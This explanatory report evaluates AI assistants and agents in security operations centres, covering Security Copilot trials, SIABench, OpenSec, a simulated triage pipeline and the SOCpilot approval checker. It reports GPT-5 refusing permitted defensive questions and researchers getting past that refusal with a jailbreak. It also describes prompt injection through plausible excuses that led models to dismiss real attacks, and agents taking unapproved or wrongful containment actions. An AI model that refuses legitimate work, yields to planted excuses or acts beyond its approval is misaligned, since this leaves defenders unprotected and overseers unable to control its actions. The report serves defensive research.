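Microsoft sells Security Copilot, an assistant for security analysts that connects a language model to the company's security products. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the target of EchoLeak, is a separate product for office work. Security Copilot gathers and explains evidence, and a person decides what to do about it. Analysts can't test a decision such as disconnecting a laptop on a copy first, as developers can with a patch, so it is more important that they understand the evidence.

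### From alert to report

Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), who work at Microsoft, describe Copilot's main functions in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*. For the laptop in the accounts department, an investigation might go like this:

1. Copilot collects the related alerts and log entries, which the analyst would otherwise open one at a time, and summarises them.
2. It explains in plain English what the script on the laptop does.
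3. The analyst asks which other machines have contacted the strange server. Copilot turns the question into a search of the logs, and it can also look up what other organisations know about the server.
4. It suggests a response, such as isolating the laptop, which the analyst accepts or rejects.
5. It drafts the incident report.

Microsoft has since added an agent for suspicious emails that also proposes a verdict on each one.

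An assistant can mislead analysts even if it can't take action itself. If Copilot writes a faulty search, the search may return nothing, and the analyst may conclude that no other machine has contacted the server.

### Microsoft's randomised trials

In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of Copilot on 149 security novices in October 2023 and on 147 professionals that winter. They gave a random half of each group Copilot and the other half the same Microsoft security tools without it. Participants investigated two simulated attacks, one involving ransomware and the other fraud through a hijacked mailbox. They answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

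| | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice score without Copilot (out of 15) | 7.15 | 9.07 |
| Multiple-choice score with Copilot | 9.67 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in the summary without Copilot (out of 15) | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Key facts in the summary with Copilot | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Estimated time saved at equal accuracy | 26% | 23% |

With Copilot, novices did almost as well on the multiple-choice questions as professionals. Perhaps Copilot supplies much of the knowledge that novices lack, but the test may also have favoured it. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks closely matched Copilot's functions. They are less sure how well it helps an analyst work out which questions to ask.

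The summaries are weaker evidence. Even without Copilot, novices included more of the key facts than professionals did, so the number of facts included is a poor measure of expertise. Participants could also paste in Copilot's own summary, and the language model that graded the results had no instruction to look for false claims, so a summary containing invented facts could still get full credit for its correct ones.

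The time savings are estimates too. Many novices without Copilot finished quickly because they gave up or guessed, so the researchers calculated how long that group would have needed to match the Copilot users' accuracy. The novices without Copilot actually took only 5 minutes longer than those with it, who believed it had saved them 38 minutes.

The questions about the right response are the most similar to the decision about the laptop. On these, Copilot raised the professionals' average score only from 2.95 to 2.97 out of 5, and those using it took 26% longer at equal accuracy. Edelman and colleagues suggest that the delay came from loading Copilot, which often took more than 20 seconds, on the shortest of the tasks. Faster software could fix this delay without improving the advice.

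Because participants were randomly assigned, the trials support the claim that Copilot improved scores on these tasks. But Microsoft designed the tasks, ran the trials and sells the product, and the professionals had to work without their usual tools. Both scenarios were also simulated attacks, so the trials didn't test whether Copilot helps analysts recognise false alarms, which make up most of the alerts in a security operations centre (SOC).

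Microsoft repeated the design with 181 freelancers doing IT administration rather than security analysis. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, report that participants with Copilot were 35% more accurate and took 30% less time. Those without Copilot could use other AI tools, and a quarter did, which makes the comparison fairer for a buyer whose staff already use ChatGPT. The gain was largest when participants had to find facts scattered across logs and write them up. On multiple-choice questions it was about 12% and not statistically significant.

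### A study of live operations

In *Selected Copilot Experiments*, Edelman (2024) calls field experiments the gold standard but cites privacy and the difficulty of measuring improvements in work quality as reasons for using a laboratory. Later that year, Bono and colleagues published an observational study of real SOCs, comparing 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that hadn't. They used records of 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024 and measured the time between an analyst opening each incident and marking it as resolved.

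Adopters might have been getting faster anyway, so the study compares the change in their times with the change elsewhere. If *A* is the adopters' typical time and *C* is the comparison group's, the reduction associated with Copilot is

1 − (*A*<sub>after</sub> / *A*<sub>before</sub>) / (*C*<sub>after</sub> / *C*<sub>before</sub>).

If adopters went from 60 minutes to 40 while the others went from 60 to 57, the reduction would be 1 − 0.667/0.95, or about 30%.

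The study found something close to this, but only from the third month after adoption. Adopters were 3% slower in the first month and 13% faster in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. The 30% reduction in the third month was barely significant (*p* = 0.0487), and its standard error implies a 95% interval from almost no reduction to about 51%. Even if Copilot had no effect, three independent tests at the 5% level would have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result. Most of the alternative analyses gave similar savings, but usually with weaker significance.

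Bono and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish that Copilot caused the reduction. An organisation that buys Copilot may have just received a larger security budget and spent some of it on more analysts. The organisations that expect the most benefit are also the most likely to buy Copilot, so others might gain less.

### Later trials, and who ran them

In 2025 Microsoft tested its agent for helping analysts decide which of the suspicious emails reported by employees are malicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that analysts with the agent gave verdicts that were 77% more accurate than a control group's and found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work.

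The second figure is closer to a measure of attacks caught, but it partly reflects the order in which analysts read the emails. Suppose 5 of 100 reported emails are malicious and an analyst has time to read 60, at one a minute. In random order, the analyst would find 3 on average in an hour. If the agent put all 5 among the first 10, the analyst would find them within ten minutes. The number found per minute would rise tenfold, but the total would rise only from 3 to 5. An analyst with time to read all 100 would find the same 5 attacks with or without the agent, but would find them sooner with it.

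Microsoft (2026) says "independent" randomised studies of the same agent found a 77% improvement in verdict accuracy. The same figure appears in a paper by a Microsoft employee, so a buyer should ask who designed the studies and who paid for them.

University researchers have also built and deployed an assistant in a working SOC, during more than a year of fieldwork. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts adapted the assistant to their needs, that those who shaped it more became more comfortable trusting its output, and that productivity improved. Greater trust is a benefit only if the output is reliable. The researchers don't sell Copilot, but they were evaluating a tool they had built themselves, and fieldwork in one SOC can't isolate the tool's effect as a randomised trial can.

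### What analysts ask for

Singh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked a language model over ten months. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Of the questions, 31% were about understanding commands, such as what a line of code on a suspicious machine would do. The analysts mostly wanted help making sense of evidence and made the high-stakes decisions themselves.

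The analysts also asked rarely, averaging about 69 questions each, or fewer than two a week, although some probably asked far more than others. An assistant used this rarely can help with an unfamiliar command, but it can't take much work off a team that handles hundreds of alerts a day.

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners, including analysts, managers and engineers, from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants rated report writing and summaries of new threats as useful and feasible. Most didn't think the models were ready to detect attacks or analyse incidents. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious without the company's schedule for context. About half the participants blamed such errors on SOCs not giving the model the right information.

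The analysts disagreed about letting a model act automatically. One considered it too risky. Another thought delay was worse, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument works for an ordinary employee's account, but not for one that runs the payment system.

The participants worried most about over-reliance, which they gave the highest risk rating in almost every interview. One manager said that somebody might skip a check because the tool works well, then skip it again, until the model was making decisions that nobody had noticed handing over. A few participants admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. The security chief of a large company said it had gone from investigating false alarms to missing attacks.

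Asking the model for explanations may not help much. Many participants wanted reasons and sources, but one engineer warned that a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer. Most preferred a model that errs towards false alarms, which gives analysts more work. In the SOC from the first section, with 1,000 alerts a day and 5 real attacks, raising the filter's false-flag rate from 5% to 10% would add about 50 false alarms a day and at best catch one more attack every four days. At ten minutes per alert, the bank's analysts would work about 33 hours for each additional attack caught. That is a small burden compared with a serious breach, provided that the analysts are still paying attention.

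These opinions come from people, mostly in Western Europe, who volunteered to talk about language models. The opinions don't measure how often the models fail. The participants didn't always follow their own advice. Many recommended running models on the company's own machines, but 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services in their SOCs.

### Which parts of an investigation models get wrong

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) measured the failures directly in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. Their benchmark, SIABench, has 25 simulated incidents with 229 questions, taken from platforms that train junior analysts. An AI agent receives the evidence, such as recorded network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory. For each question, it plans a step, runs a command, summarises the output and decides what to do next.

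The researchers rewrote questions that gave too much away. Instead of asking which script the attacker had used to steal passwords, for instance, they asked whether there was any evidence of password theft and, if so, whether a script was involved.

Of the 11 models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, answering 82% of the questions correctly on average, but it got everything right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got everything right in 5. Each incident has about nine questions, so if errors were independent, a model that is right 82% of the time would get everything right in 17% of incidents (0.82<sup>9</sup>). Claude's figure was 32%, partly because errors tend to cluster. If a model fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic, it will also fail every later question about that PDF.

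Both models correctly answered at least 90% of the questions about spotting an attacker who was scanning the network. They did worse on how the attacker had got in (71% for Claude and 67% for GPT-5) and how the attacker had avoided detection (74% for both). These gaps are serious because a team that doesn't know how an intruder got in may rebuild the laptop and leave the same route open. In the one hard incident that required memory analysis, Claude answered a third of the questions correctly and GPT-5 about a quarter.

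Older models often got stuck repeating the same command or gave up. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, it usually gave a confident wrong answer instead. This is worse in an adviser because the analyst gets no sign that the answer is wrong.

The models did much better on a separate test of alert triage. GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 80 false alarms and recognised 52 of 55 real attacks. But a model that mistook 3.7% of false alarms for attacks would still have about a 5% chance of dismissing all 80 correctly. At that error rate, the SOC with 1,000 alerts a day would have about 37 false alarms flagged as attacks daily. GPT-5 also missed about 5% of the real attacks, much like the filter in the first section. These errors matter more when the AI closes alerts without a person, as in the simulated pipeline in the next section.

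The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later ones would probably score higher. Some of the incidents may have been in the models' training data, though GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions about incidents published after its training data ended. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because somebody had already written the questions. GPT-5 treated some defensive questions as violations of its usage policy, so the researchers finished the test with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.

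### Time saved and attacks stopped

Microsoft says its email agent saves analysts at one US hospital network more than 200 hours a month. This would improve security if the analysts used the time to investigate incidents they would otherwise have ignored. Bono and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 67% of incidents go unresolved. But if the hospital network used the saving to employ fewer analysts, it would be no better defended.

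Time to resolution can improve when security gets worse. If an analyst would need 30 minutes to recognise a real attack but accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict from the AI after two, the incident counts as resolved 28 minutes faster, although the attacker is still in the network. Microsoft's live study also measured time only from when an analyst opened the incident, so it didn't count the hours an alert might have waited in the queue.

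A better test would be to plant harmless simulated attacks among the real alerts and give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the analysts. The SOC would count how many planted attacks each group recognised and measure the time from the attacker's first action to containment. The organisers would know which attacks were planted, so they could count a wrong verdict as a miss.

If analysts recognise 80% of planted attacks without the assistant and 90% with it, such a trial needs about 200 attacks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot for one SOC, but Microsoft's live study covered 177 organisations. With that many organisations, two or three planted attacks at each would be roughly enough, though the trial would need somewhat more if analysts in the same organisation tend to make the same mistakes.

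Rechecking a sample of closed alerts is simpler but much less informative. The filter in the first section closes about 945 alerts a day and misses an attack every four days, so only about one closed alert in 3,800 is a real attack. A reviewer who rechecked a thousand of them would probably find no attacks.

### How junior analysts learn

Tier 1 analysts learn what is normal on a network by reading mostly dull alerts. If an assistant reads the alerts for them, the SOC may eventually run short of people who can take over tier 2 and tier 3 work. One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed compared this loss of skill to losing the ability to read a paper map, and expected SOCs to end up with a generation of analysts who can't work without the tool.

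Microsoft argues the opposite, and one of its managers compares Copilot to a coach sitting next to a junior analyst (Microsoft, 2024). Some of the interviews support this. One company uses a language model to train new staff and generate exercises for them, and its security chief says they now learn the job much faster. At another, juniors ask a searchable assistant instead of senior colleagues. This frees the seniors for other work, though they may lose a chance to notice what a junior has misunderstood.

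The trials can't show whether novices learned anything from Copilot, because the novices could use it during the tests. Researchers would have to train one group with the assistant and another without it, then test both groups without it. There is some reason to worry, because novices gained the most accuracy from Copilot, but some practitioners think only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. The novices in Microsoft's trial also thought Copilot had saved them about seven times as much time as it had, so their confidence in a tool is a poor guide to its value.

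The bank could have junior analysts record their own verdict on some alerts before they see the AI's, and send the disagreements to a senior colleague. Checking 20 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take a little over three hours of junior time. It would give juniors practice, show the bank how often the AI is wrong, and make it harder for people to agree with the AI out of habit. The bank could also test its analysts without the assistant a few times a year, because they will have to work without it if the service fails during an attack or the model refuses to process the attacker's code, as commercial models did at Hugging Face.

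## A simulated detection pipeline: AI that closes alerts and isolates machines

Security Copilot leaves the decision to an analyst. A SOC could save more time by letting a model close alerts it classifies as harmless and isolate machines it classifies as compromised, but measuring how many attacks this would miss is dangerous on a live network. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested this approach in a simulated company, where the simulation's records identified every attack.

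### The simulated company

Canale modelled the company on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The company has 200 employees with 343 computers, and 23 services running on 166 servers. Software generates about 415,000 events a day, such as logins, commands typed on servers and database queries, in 35 kinds of log.

The simulation includes 26 types of attack. Some leave traces in only one kind of log, while others leave them in several, as when an insider uses emergency administrator access without an emergency, logs in to servers and reads customers' data. The simulation also includes harmless activity that looks like an attack, such as nightly backups and engineers using the same emergency access during a real outage. Every event carries a hidden label, so Canale could follow each attack from its first trace to the analysts' queue, or see where it dropped out.

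### From weak signals to an alert

The pipeline has three stages:

1. Detectors look for known attack patterns or unusual behaviour and turn events into signals.
2. Fusion combines signals about the same person or machine and raises an alert when enough of them accumulate.
3. In triage, a language model reads each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the employee's role and usual hours. It answers "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and states its confidence.

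Fusion gives each person or machine a risk score *r* between 0 and 1. When a signal with weight *w* arrives, the new score is

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

Suppose the laptop in the accounts department contacts a strange server (*w* = 0.5) and moments later runs an unknown program (*w* = 0.4). Its risk score rises from 0 to 0.5, and then to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, which is enough for an alert when two signals agree. The score halves every six hours, so older events count for less.

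A signal counts for less if its rule fires often. If the detector gives it a score *s* and the rule fires *f* times a day, then

*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10).

A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.07 if it fires 100 times a day. This weighting cut false positives from 290 to 30 a day without reducing the number of attacks found.

The best version of fusion also passes 40% of a signal's weight to whatever is linked to its source, for example from a laptop to its owner. With this change, the pipeline found 81% of attacks that cross several kinds of system, up from 62% at the same number of false positives.

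### Ten false positives a day

Canale ranks each system's alerts by score and measures the share of attacks found before false positives exceed ten a day. Without such a limit, the crudest detectors look excellent. Matching events against known patterns finds 73% of attacks but raises 4,640 false positives a day. If each took ten minutes to read, a company of 200 people would need nearly 100 full-time analysts. Within the limit of ten false positives a day, pattern matching finds no attacks, while the best version of fusion finds 71%.

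### Letting the model close any alert

In the next test, two of Google's models read the alerts from a simpler version of fusion that doesn't pass risk between linked machines and people. They could close any alert they classified as benign with at least 70% confidence. The results cover a day and a half with 73 attacks, 39 of which fusion had detected.

| Triage | False positives a day | Alerts about attacks closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
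|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Flash-lite with limits on closing | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |

The models removed about 90% of the false positives, and the share of remaining alerts that were real rose from 57% to 88%. A SOC manager would be pleased with these usual figures, but neither measures how many alerts for real attacks the models also removed. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this either, because a model that closed every alert in the first section's SOC would be right 99.5% of the time.

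Even the number of attack alerts closed can be misleading, because what matters to a SOC is how many attacks have no alert left. One attack may raise several alerts, and analysts need to see only one of them. In another variant, where the most severe signals bypassed Gemini 4, the model closed 22 attack alerts, one more than before, but the number of attacks with no alert left fell from 12 to 9.

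The models made these mistakes by classifying real evidence of an attack as harmless. Every event they cited was in the alert, and when Canale repeated a run, all 169 verdicts were the same. Neither checking the citations nor running the models again would therefore have caught the mistakes.

### A policy that decides before the model

Canale's remedy is a fixed policy, written as ordinary software, that decides which alerts the model may close:

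1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program trying to break out of its isolated environment, go straight to analysts.
2. Any other alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more also goes to analysts, without the model reading it.
3. Gemini 4 reads the rest and can close an alert only if it is at least 90% confident.

The model also received better alerts, from the version of fusion that passes risk between linked people and machines.

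Across three simulations, the detectors and fusion found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and only 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks still had another alert, so none was missed because of the closures. False positives fell from 17.8 a day to 5.8.

Losing none of 25 attacks is encouraging, but if the attacks were independent, the true loss rate could still be as high as 11%. Canale then ran three new simulations with the same design, and the model erased four of the 128 detected attacks.

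The policy accounts for less of the improvement than Canale claims. With no policy, Gemini 4 could judge every alert from the better version of fusion, and it erased only four of the 127 attacks. In one simulation, the same model kept 37% of all attacks with alerts from the simpler fusion and 67% with alerts from the better one. Most of the improvement therefore came from the alerts, which gave analysts several chances to notice each attack.

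A policy matters more when the model is weak. Canale also trained a small model that a company could run on its own machines, as Hugging Face did for its investigation. Every example in the training data had a confidence of 90%, so the model gave that figure with every answer. The confidence requirement therefore never stopped it, and it erased 15 of the 25 attacks. The risk-score rule still worked because it doesn't depend on the model's output.

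Further training with rewards made this small model worse at handling unfamiliar attacks. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. It gained half a point for sending an attack to a person and nothing for sending a false alarm. If an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack, closing it scores (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* on average, and sending it to a person scores 0.5*p*. Closing therefore scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% across six training runs. The rewards are a plausible but unproven cause, since a penalty five times as large had mixed results.

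A bank would want a much lower threshold. If a missed attack costs *M*, reviewing an alert costs *c*, and *p* is the probability that the alert is real, the bank should close the alert only when *pM* is less than *c*. If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as a review, a person should review any alert with more than a 0.1% chance of being real.

### Excuses work better than commands

Canale also tested prompt injection through text that intruders write, such as the names of their programs or their reasons for requesting emergency access. Fixed commands telling the model to treat the activity as harmless made flash-lite close the alert for one attack, but Gemini 4 closed none.

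A second language model then played an attacker that revised its text after seeing each verdict. Its successful attempts used plausible excuses, such as a claim that somebody had approved the work as maintenance, and contained no commands. Flash-lite had already closed 19 of 46 attacks without any manipulation. The attacker got it to close 56% of the others within eight attempts, or 30% when the limits on closing applied. Gemini 4 resisted better, closing 4 of 28 attacks without manipulation and 17% of the rest with it, or 8% when the limits applied.

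The success of excuses matches Pandey and Bhujang's earlier result with forged administrator notes. Canale's models had instructions to treat every field as data and never as a command, but this doesn't protect against an excuse, because an excuse is false data rather than a command. A better defence would be to have software check the claimed maintenance against a record that the intruder can't edit.

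The attacker saw every verdict, an advantage real intruders rarely have. More than 80% of its attempts led the model to call the activity malicious, so an intruder who experimented like this on a live network would probably raise the alarm. Against the complete pipeline, the attacker targeted seven attacks and erased none. Gemini 4 twice closed the alert the attacker was targeting, but another alert about the same attack contained no text the attacker could change. Seven attacks is a small sample, and the attacker was a small model with a limited budget.

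### Isolating machines without approval

Canale next compared two ways of containing the 73 attacks. In one, a person reviewed every alert. In the other, the model immediately isolated the person or machine if it classified the activity as malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed the alert if it classified the activity as benign, and sent all other alerts to a person.

| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts alone |
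|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions a day | none | 16, of which 2 wrongful |

The faster system contained fewer attacks because the model was also closing alerts. When it mistook an attack for harmless activity, nobody reviewed the alert and the attacker carried on. The two medians therefore describe different sets of attacks, and the 17 that the model recognised may have been easier for people too. The human times are also less reliable than they look because the simulation drew each reviewer's delay from an assumed pattern of working hours.

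A SOC could grant only one of the two permissions, letting the model isolate laptops immediately but having a person review every alert it considers harmless. That would require far more than six reviews a day, but it should keep most of the speed and miss fewer attacks. Canale didn't test this combination. A good reason to prefer it is that employees who lose their connection by mistake will call the help desk, whereas nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, so the SOC may never learn of it.

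The two wrongful actions a day hit harmless activity that resembled an attack, such as an engineer's work on an outage. Isolating that engineer's laptop could prolong the outage for everyone. Requiring 95% confidence barely helped, with 1.3 of 14 daily actions still wrongful.

A real company would probably see a much worse ratio, because the simulated one faces about 49 attacks a day. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the 14 other isolations a day would fall to about one a week. The two wrongful ones a day would continue, so about 93% of all isolations would be mistakes. Canale concludes that automatic action suits only a narrow set of cases with high confidence and a low blast radius.

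### OpenSec: agents that contain too much

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested containment more directly. An agent investigates a simulated intrusion that starts with a deceptive email, then progresses to stolen passwords and data theft. At each of up to 15 steps, the agent can search logs, read an email or alert, isolate a machine, block a web domain, reset an account or submit its report. The attacker keeps advancing until the agent contains the attack. Four models each handled 40 incidents. The last column of the table can be derived from the other two.

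| Model | Incidents in which it contained anything | Incidents with a wrongful containment | Share with a wrongful containment when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

These percentages count incidents with at least one wrongful action. About 30% of the models' individual containments were wrong. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often isolated or blocked something harmless as well. They made between 46% and 63% of their containments before looking up trustworthy evidence about the target.

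Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it waited until about the eleventh step to act, while GPT-5.2 acted at the fourth, and because it took a wrongful action in fewer incidents. But much of the difference in wrongful actions comes from Claude acting less often. Claude made a wrongful containment in 72% of the incidents where it acted, a slightly higher rate than DeepSeek's, so investigating longer didn't clearly lead to better choices.

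Attackers could also use planted text to cause wrongful containment. When the text fitted the context of the incident, the agent's actions included a machine name or web address found only in that text in 15% to 25% of cases. Obvious commands succeeded in at most 7%. This agrees with Canale's result about excuses, though the danger there was a missed attack.

The models in Canale's study dismissed too much, while those in Barnes's OpenSec contained too much, probably because the set-ups differed. Canale's instructions included a warning that legitimate activity often looks suspicious. In OpenSec, every incident was a real attack, the instructions listed the containment tools with examples, and the agent had no way to ask a person for approval. A bank therefore can't assume that a model is naturally cautious or hasty, and has to test it with the instructions and tools it will actually use.

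OpenSec covers one kind of attack, follows a fixed sequence and tests each model on only 40 incidents. Barnes didn't test people on the same incidents, so we don't know how often a hurried analyst would isolate the wrong machine.

### Other tests of alert triage

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents wrongly close many alerts. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network and gave agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The agents had to search the logs for evidence themselves. Five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, dismissed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts.

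The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30% when they returned something. Asking an agent to review its own verdicts made them less accurate. In one design the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

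Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it to an analyst. An investigator agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. A challenger, which sees the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, looks for gaps and contradictions. A judge then decides, and may close the alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity is harmless or the search was sufficiently complete. AIDA dismissed only 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

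The extra agents may not explain this. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the investigator alone caught the same share of attack alerts as all three agents together, while processing less than a fifth as much text. Adding the challenger and judge reduced false alarms from five to one. AIDA's investigator is instructed not to treat an empty search as proof that an alert is harmless, and a SOC could easily adopt that rule.

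The test data was also unusually easy. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A playbook that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, compared with AIDA's seven, and raised no false alarms. The other five attack alerts involved quieter activity, and AIDA missed four of them.

Jajodia and colleagues got a more favourable result, with GPT-5 recognising 52 of 55 real attacks, in a test that supplied the relevant network recording with each alert. The comparison is loose because GPT-5 is also a newer model than GPT-4.1, but the gap fits the idea that models are better at reading evidence than at finding it. In the same test, the small GPT-4o mini tended towards false alarms, treating 34 of 80 harmless alerts as attacks.

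Companies already use such agents on real alerts. Google Cloud says its triage agent has investigated over 5 million alerts and does in 60 seconds what typically takes an analyst 30 minutes. The company also says analysts keep control of critical, high-impact actions. But customers can't work out from these figures how many real attacks the agent dismissed.

### Simulated attacks and real logs

Canale's study is a preprint by a single author, who also wrote the design it tests. The paper does report many results that count against the design, and its code and results are public, so others can check them.

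The most serious weakness is in the detection rules, which run before the triage model. Ten of the 26 attack types were not used to tune these rules. The complete pipeline detected only 14 of 81 attacks of those ten types (17%), compared with 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types used for tuning. A better triage model can't fix this, because it can't catch an attack that never raised an alert.

The pipelines performed poorly on real logs. Canale ran them on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a red-team exercise. Even with 100 false positives a day allowed, they detected the red team only once, through a single alert. These records come from one kind of log, so there was little for fusion to combine, whereas the simulated company logs everything and has a record of who owns every machine. On real records from a computer in a DARPA exercise, one method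 found all three attacks but raised 109 false positives a day. No method found any of the attacks when limited to ten false positives a day.

Company size also affected the results. When the simulated company grew tenfold, the share of attacks that one of the better pipelines found within the limit fell from 62% to 32%, because there was ten times as much harmless activity for each attack. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a pipeline would perform at a bank. The finding that models dismiss real attacks is more reliable, because Tsegai and colleagues found the same thing with different data and a different model.

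The bank could measure the problem on its own network before giving a model any authority. For a few weeks, the model would record which alerts it would close while analysts still read them all. The bank would add harmless simulated attacks, including types that nobody had used to tune the rules, and count how many would have been left with no alert. If the results were good, it could let the model close a few kinds of alert that independent records can confirm as harmless, such as large transfers that match the backup schedule. It could also pre-authorise the model to isolate ordinary staff laptops, up to an hourly limit. Actions on servers and administrators' accounts should still require approval. Software can check the model's proposed response against the bank's approval rules, as a system called SOCpilot does.

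## SOCpilot: checking AI response plans against an organisation's approval rules

SOCpilot, a research system from May 2026, uses an ordinary program to check a language model's incident response plans before an analyst reads them. The program compares each plan with the organisation's rules and removes anything that breaks the rules.

SOCpilot's developers tested it on 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for response plans and compared these with what the SOC's analysts had recorded for the same incidents. Nobody carried out the models' plans, so the study measures whether the plans followed the rules, not whether they would have stopped an attack.

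### What the program checks

The model receives an incident file with the basic details and a sample of the logs. It also receives a catalogue of five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a machine, resetting administrators' passwords, blocking traffic to an outside address, and restoring a machine to service. It must answer with a list of actions from the catalogue and can't run any of them itself.

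The organisation's rules can make a step mandatory, set the order of steps or require approval. In this study, isolating and restoring a machine needed approval. The program can insert a missing step, reorder steps, remove a step or hold a step until a person approves it. It always produces the same result from the same plan and rules.

Suppose an intruder has used an administrator's password to get into one of the bank's file servers. The duty manager has approved isolating the server and nothing else. The model proposes four steps:

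| Proposed step | In the catalogue | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the server | Yes | Needed and on record | Kept |
| 2. Restore the server from last night's backup | Yes | Needed, none on record | Removed or held |
| 3. Collect forensic evidence | Yes | Not needed | Kept |
| 4. Reset administrators' passwords | Yes | Not needed | Kept |

Restoring the server is a normal part of incident response, so a check against the catalogue alone would allow it. Here it breaks two rules, because nobody has approved it and it would overwrite the evidence before anyone had copied it. Moving it to the end of the plan would fix the order but not the missing approval. The model couldn't supply that approval by writing "approved by the duty manager" next to the step, as long as the program looks for approvals only in the bank's own records.

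### Results for 200 incidents

Each model drafted two plans for every incident, one with the rules in its instructions and one without, which made 800 plans in total.

| Model | Rules in its instructions | Plans that broke a rule | Actions removed | Analysts' steps included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 36% | 73 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 87% | 182 | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 54% | 113 | 81% |
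| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 47% | 98 | 74% |

The program removed 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations), all because they lacked approval. None of the 800 plans contained an action outside the catalogue.

When told the rules, GPT-5.2 broke them slightly less often, by a margin the researchers consider too small to matter in practice, while Claude broke them more than twice as often. Three repetitions of the experiment gave nearly the same overall results. The researchers don't explain Claude's increase. Perhaps a rule about restoring machines made Claude more likely to propose restoring one, since its restorations rose from 65 to 173. Or it may have assumed that the analyst reading the plan would give the approval.

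Removing the 466 actions didn't reduce baseline task recall, the share of the analysts' steps that the models' plans included. This result was close to inevitable, so it is weak evidence that the check has no downside. No analyst's plan included restoring a machine, so deleting a restoration could never remove a step that an analyst had taken. The researchers also had no access to the organisation's approval logs and inferred approval from the analysts' recorded tasks. The program removed 35 isolations, the same number that the models proposed and the analysts did not, so it apparently treated isolation as approved wherever the analysts had isolated a machine.

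None of the analysts' 200 plans broke either of the two active rules, because the plans contained no restorations and their isolations were counted as approved. The lack of violations is therefore weak evidence that analysts follow approval rules better than models do. Some of the models' restorations may also have been sensible suggestions for later, and a suggestion to an analyst is much less dangerous than an unapproved action.

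A working SOC would probably want the program to hold such actions for approval rather than delete them. On these incidents, that would have produced 466 approval requests for 800 plans, all for actions the analysts hadn't taken. When Claude had the rules in its instructions, 93% of the actions left in its plans matched the analysts' after the program deleted the unapproved ones. The researchers calculated that this would fall to 67% if the program held them instead.

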